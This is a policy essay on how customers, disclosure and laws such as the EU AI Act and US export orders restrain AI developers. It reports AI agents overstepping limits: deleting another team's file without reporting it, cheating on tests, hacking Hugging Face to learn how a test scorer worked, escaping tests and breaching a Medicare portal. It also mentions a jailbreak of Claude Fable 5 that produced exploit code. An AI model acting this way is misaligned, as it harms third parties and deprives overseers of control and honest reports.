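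*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and runs every variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

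Clients have more reason to act on these results than on a grade for corporate governance, because they bear the loss when an agent deletes the wrong file. But the tracker is only days old, so it is too early to know whether clients will switch or developers will improve in response. Google's newer model did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google released both before the tracker appeared.

None of these projects tracks sales, and no published figures link a poor score to lost customers. A corporate buyer might drop a supplier over a poor score without outsiders knowing.

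### Promises that companies missed or rewrote

Companies have faced few consequences for missing safety deadlines. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Google called the March release experimental, but 60 British politicians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international commitment. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying the model was not advanced enough to need one. None of the three withdrew its product, and no regulator could fine them for breaking a voluntary promise.

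Employees have sometimes made a broken promise more damaging to a company. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and joined Anthropic, a competitor. He said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and outsiders learned of a problem that no audit had found.

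A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. The Future of Life Institute's graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and called such changes "moving goalposts". Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

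Anthropic's change reveals the most about reputation. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in the last week of February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That argument may be right, but it applied just as much when Anthropic made the promise.

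Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week, and Claude gained users. People evidently noticed the public confrontation far more than the revised policy. The institute's graders recommended that Anthropic reverse the revision, but still gave the company the top overall grade, a C+, the same as before. Anthropic may have lost some trust among specialists, but it suffered no visible commercial loss.

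### Agents that broke into other people's systems

When a company rewrites a promise, the public can see the change. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents were involved in a series of break-ins that outsiders could learn about only if the company, a victim or a reporter revealed them.

The best-documented incident occurred in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

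METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could report this because OpenAI let three investigators work in its offices for six days in all. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. When they complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. However, OpenAI decided which dates they would examine and excluded its own handling of the incident from their remit. OpenAI was unusually open for an AI company, but the investigators could see only what it agreed to show them. It could not easily have kept the attack itself secret, since Hugging Face was free to report it.

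On August 5, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had disclosed two more escapes, one of which ended in a break-in to a real website. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government and the people whose data the portal handled could not respond because they did not know about the breach.

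No published figures show users or business clients leaving OpenAI over any of these incidents. That fits the stock-market evidence on pollution, since the victims here were also third parties. Australians with Medicare records could not protect themselves by cancelling ChatGPT, and ChatGPT still worked as well for its subscribers. Some clients may have asked OpenAI for reassurance or tighter contracts, which would also be a reputational cost, but such requests are rarely public.

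Politicians reacted much more visibly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of the US Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack, and several governments began inquiries. Politicians answer to third parties as well as to customers, so harm to third parties can threaten a company's political goodwill even when its sales are unaffected.

Customers, the people best placed to punish a developer, do notice failures in their own work, but mostly minor ones. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mostly on sites that programmers use. About 43% involved agents doing more than their users had asked, and 17% involved destructive actions such as deleting files. Nobody has verified the reports. An AI model sorted them and rated nearly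 four-fifths of the incidents as minor or negligible, and only 3.4% as severe.

### Models that stay inside the company

If a company never releases a model, no users can compare its answers, post complaints or cancel their subscriptions. Most of the graders would also miss the model, because the White House commitments dealt largely with safety before public release, the transparency index scores each company's flagship product, and Gray Swan tests released models.

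A company can still gain a great deal from a model it has not released. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research. These systems may have wider access than any customer would give them, and regulators may not know they exist. Several of the dangers people worry about most do not require a release. Someone could steal the weights, or a model could escape the company's control, as OpenAI's agents did during testing.

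Using a model only internally also lowers the chance that anyone traces a harm to the company. In the earlier example of a risky release, a 10% chance of discovery meant an expected reputational loss of $200 million. If secrecy cut that chance to 1%, the expected loss would be $20 million.

Employees are the main exception because they can see these models, and some have told reporters that they consider them unsafe. Graders are also beginning to ask about internal use. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks before its staff use a model widely, rather than afterwards. It credited Google DeepMind with adding internal use to its safety framework, but said it was unclear who at the company could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Without access to the company, graders can judge only the written policy.

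### Whether candour pays

Publishing an incident can benefit a company. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good safety record might limit the damage to a developer's reputation if its model is later involved in a large-scale accident, and customers can give a company credit for its record only if they know about it. Kierans and colleagues add a legal argument for documenting precautions. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for carrying no working radio, although most tugboats had none. A company that documents its precautions can therefore defend itself better. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. But records can also hurt a company if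 they show that managers knew of a danger and went ahead.

Outsiders may punish the companies that disclose the most, which is the case against candour. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents. One publishes them all, while the other publishes none and reporters uncover two. Anyone who counts the known incidents will think the first company is ten times as dangerous. OpenAI's 19 cases can be misread in the same way, because the number depends as much on how hard OpenAI looked and how much it chose to publish as on how its agents compare with others.

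Letting in outside testers carries a similar risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before release with some safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A developer that keeps testers out avoids such headlines. The article also links to accounts that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each published of real incidents in their own tests. For a similar case at Meta, it links to a Reuters story about another outlet's report.

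In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence should not protect sellers if buyers know that each one has a test result and could publish it. The seller with the best result will publish it. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, which gives the seller with the next best result a reason to publish, and this continues until only the worst is left. The argument fails if buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to hide. The public cannot tell this about AI incidents, because a company that reports none may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may be withholding them.

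Scorecards name the companies that refuse to answer, which makes silence a little more damaging to their reputations. The four companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 received the four lowest grades, perhaps partly because the graders had less evidence to go on. The companies evidently preferred low grades to answering. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents would do more to remove the advantage of staying silent. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

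## How laws and government orders have restrained AI companies

A government can demand documents from an AI company, fine it or order a product off the market without waiting for customers to punish the company. Officials in Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 issued orders that took leading AI models out of use, and both times the company complied within about two days.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

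On March 20, 2023, a data leak briefly exposed some ChatGPT users' chats and payment details to other users. Ten days later, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the regulator's president issued the order as an urgent measure under its internal rules. The order relied on the regulator's power under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to limit data processing.

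Italy's regulator said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models, told users too little and did not protect children under 13. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

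On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions. By April 28 OpenAI had let users keep their chats out of its training data and published more about how it used personal information, and ChatGPT returned. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also mentions an age check and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. OpenAI made them within four weeks of the order, which supports that view.

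The changes to ChatGPT outlasted the fine. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but a court in Rome suspended the fine and then annulled it in March 2026. The judges relied on a single point about jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). By then no other European privacy regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

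Ireland's regulator also changed companies' conduct without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way for people to object. In August 2024 the regulator took X to court over its use of posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

### The order that withdrew two Claude models

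Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order on June 12, 2026, to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

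The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The department can tell a company by private letter that certain exports now need a licence, without first publishing a rule. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic instead applied to foreigners everywhere.

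Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and opinions it issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had indicated that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it and negotiated.

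On June 26 the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic made concessions to redeploy Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing.

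The gain in safety is less certain. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government never published the order or its evidence. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Some also suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk.

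The order had two effects that a boycott could hardly have had. It restricted use by the company's own foreign employees, and it influenced a competitor almost at once. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, which it called a short-term step. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration.

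### Voluntary testing, backed by a threat

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share advanced models with the government voluntarily. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved this was a licensing system in practice. In August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

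A developer that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight has good reason to cooperate with the government. But it cannot tell in advance what officials will consider unsafe, and officials could use the same threat to punish a company for its politics. They can also drop the matter at any time. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

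### The EU's powers over advanced models

The EU's process is set out in law and moves much more slowly. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, a group presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must notify the European Commission about such models, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks and loss of control.

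These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, examine a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers in reserve.

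The first test concerns AI agents that escaped during the summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but its AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October the office sent both companies formal requests for information. Its first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

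By early December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal investigations could open that month or in January. That would be about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas ChatGPT's users reacted to the Pentagon contract within a day. But the law, unlike a boycott, protects the hacked organisations whether or not they are customers.

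The Act may not cover testing, however. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Others told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption does apply, the law, like public pressure, will do little about models that have not been released.

### State laws in California and New York

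California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers some of the ways companies use their own models internally. Large developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count.

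New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state is known to have stopped a release. The clearest effect so far is that developers published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

### What the penalties are worth

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. For companies with annual revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

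| Loss to a company with $50 billion in revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum California penalty for one violation | $1 million |
| 1.5 million average app users leave for a year | $13.5 million |
| 1.5 million subscribers paying $20 a month leave for a year | $360 million |
| A model that brings in a third of revenue is withdrawn for 19 days | About $870 million |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.5 billion |

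The QuitGPT campaign has 1.5 million supporters by its own count. Even if all of them had been ChatGPT subscribers who canceled permanently, the maximum EU fine would be over four times the revenue OpenAI lost in a year. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which OpenAI brings in about every ten minutes.

The withdrawal figure assumes that customers pay nothing while the model is unavailable. On that assumption, a 33-day withdrawal would cost the company as much as the largest possible fine, and the company would start losing revenue immediately. The true loss would be smaller because many customers would switch to the company's other models.

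The Commission has yet to fine anyone under these powers, and a company would give less weight to a fine it might never have to pay. In the earlier example, a release would earn $400 million, with a 10% chance of discovery and a reputational loss of $2 billion if discovered. Adding a $1.5 billion fine would bring the expected loss to $350 million, which is still less than the release would earn, so the company would go ahead. If the chance of discovery rose to 12%, the expected loss would be $420 million and the company would hold back. The Commission's power to examine models may therefore matter as much as the size of its fines.

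### Fixed limits or flexible duties

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that lawmakers should mostly avoid fixed limits on AI. A fixed rule requires the regulator to know in advance what is safe, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that. A rule can also miss its purpose. If the law forbids developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by postcode, which often correlates with race.

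"Leashes, Not Guardrails" argues for management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to find and control its own risks, under constant human supervision, but lets it choose the methods. The paper compares this to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold. It cites Italy's initial ban on ChatGPT as an example of the opposite approach. The EU's duties for advanced models are largely management-based.

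Companies can treat flexible duties as paperwork. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also let companies choose their own methods, and its members did no better than non-members. Oversight by regulators doesn't always prevent this. Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. Human supervision can also fail. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while the person meant to watch the road was allegedly watching television.

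A regulator that can inspect and fine companies should achieve more with flexible duties than a trade association could, if its staff understand the technology. Fixed rules still suit harms that lawmakers can describe precisely. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since December 2, 2026. Regulators can enforce it without judging a company's safety management.

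### Laws that politicians delay or repeal

The amendment that introduced this ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It took effect six days before the first of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and moved them to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delayed duties include standards for the statistical properties of training data, which Coglianese and Crum give as an example of a fixed rule.

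American rules have been easier to undo because many came from the president alone. President Biden ordered leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled that order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Loesel (2026) in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. Trump argued that it threatened to slow innovation and let China take the lead. Rivalry with China also weakened the stigma against military work by helping AI companies justify their return to it.

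State laws have been harder to remove. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing them. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that the administration will still intervene when it sees a security threat, but in November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

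The administration's main agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Trump and leading AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check.

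Unlike the voluntary commitments of 2023, the Accord has deadlines and outside auditors. Its signatories may also take it more seriously because they know what the Commerce Department did in June. But no law requires them to continue following the Accord if the next administration loses interest.

### From public anger to law, and back

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a common pattern with new technologies, in which harms accumulate, reporters publicise them and voters demand that politicians act. The nudification ban fits this pattern well, as it began to apply eleven months after the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, and the victims were easy to sympathise with. The same amendment postponed rules on the statistical properties of training data, which few voters were demanding.

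The US midterm elections of November 2026 are harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

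Both could be right, because politicians may act on an issue they think voters care about even if it changed few votes. Transformer also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that strong legislation has become much more likely. Legislation would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Legal action can in turn expose facts that make people angry. The workplace press releases that frightened employers depended on official inspections, and lawsuits made public both the Character.AI conversations and the Pentagon's internal memo about Anthropic. The AI Act may expose fewer such facts. The European Commission has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, but it will keep their reports confidential, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*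 (2026). The public may therefore hear about a problem only if the Commission acts on it.

Companies can also use a good reputation to prevent new laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Campaigning for a new law takes money and effort, so a company can prevent a campaign by improving its conduct just enough that campaigning no longer seems worthwhile. In the paper's data on American factories, toxic emissions fell more where environmental groups had more members, which suggests that companies were responding to the threat of regulation.

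By that reasoning, a company's voluntary safety work can be real and still protect the public less than a law would have. The work also lasts only as long as the threat of a law does. Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023, when alarm about ChatGPT was fresh. Brookings reports that in May 2025, after Trump had cancelled Biden's order, Altman told senators there was no need for regulation.
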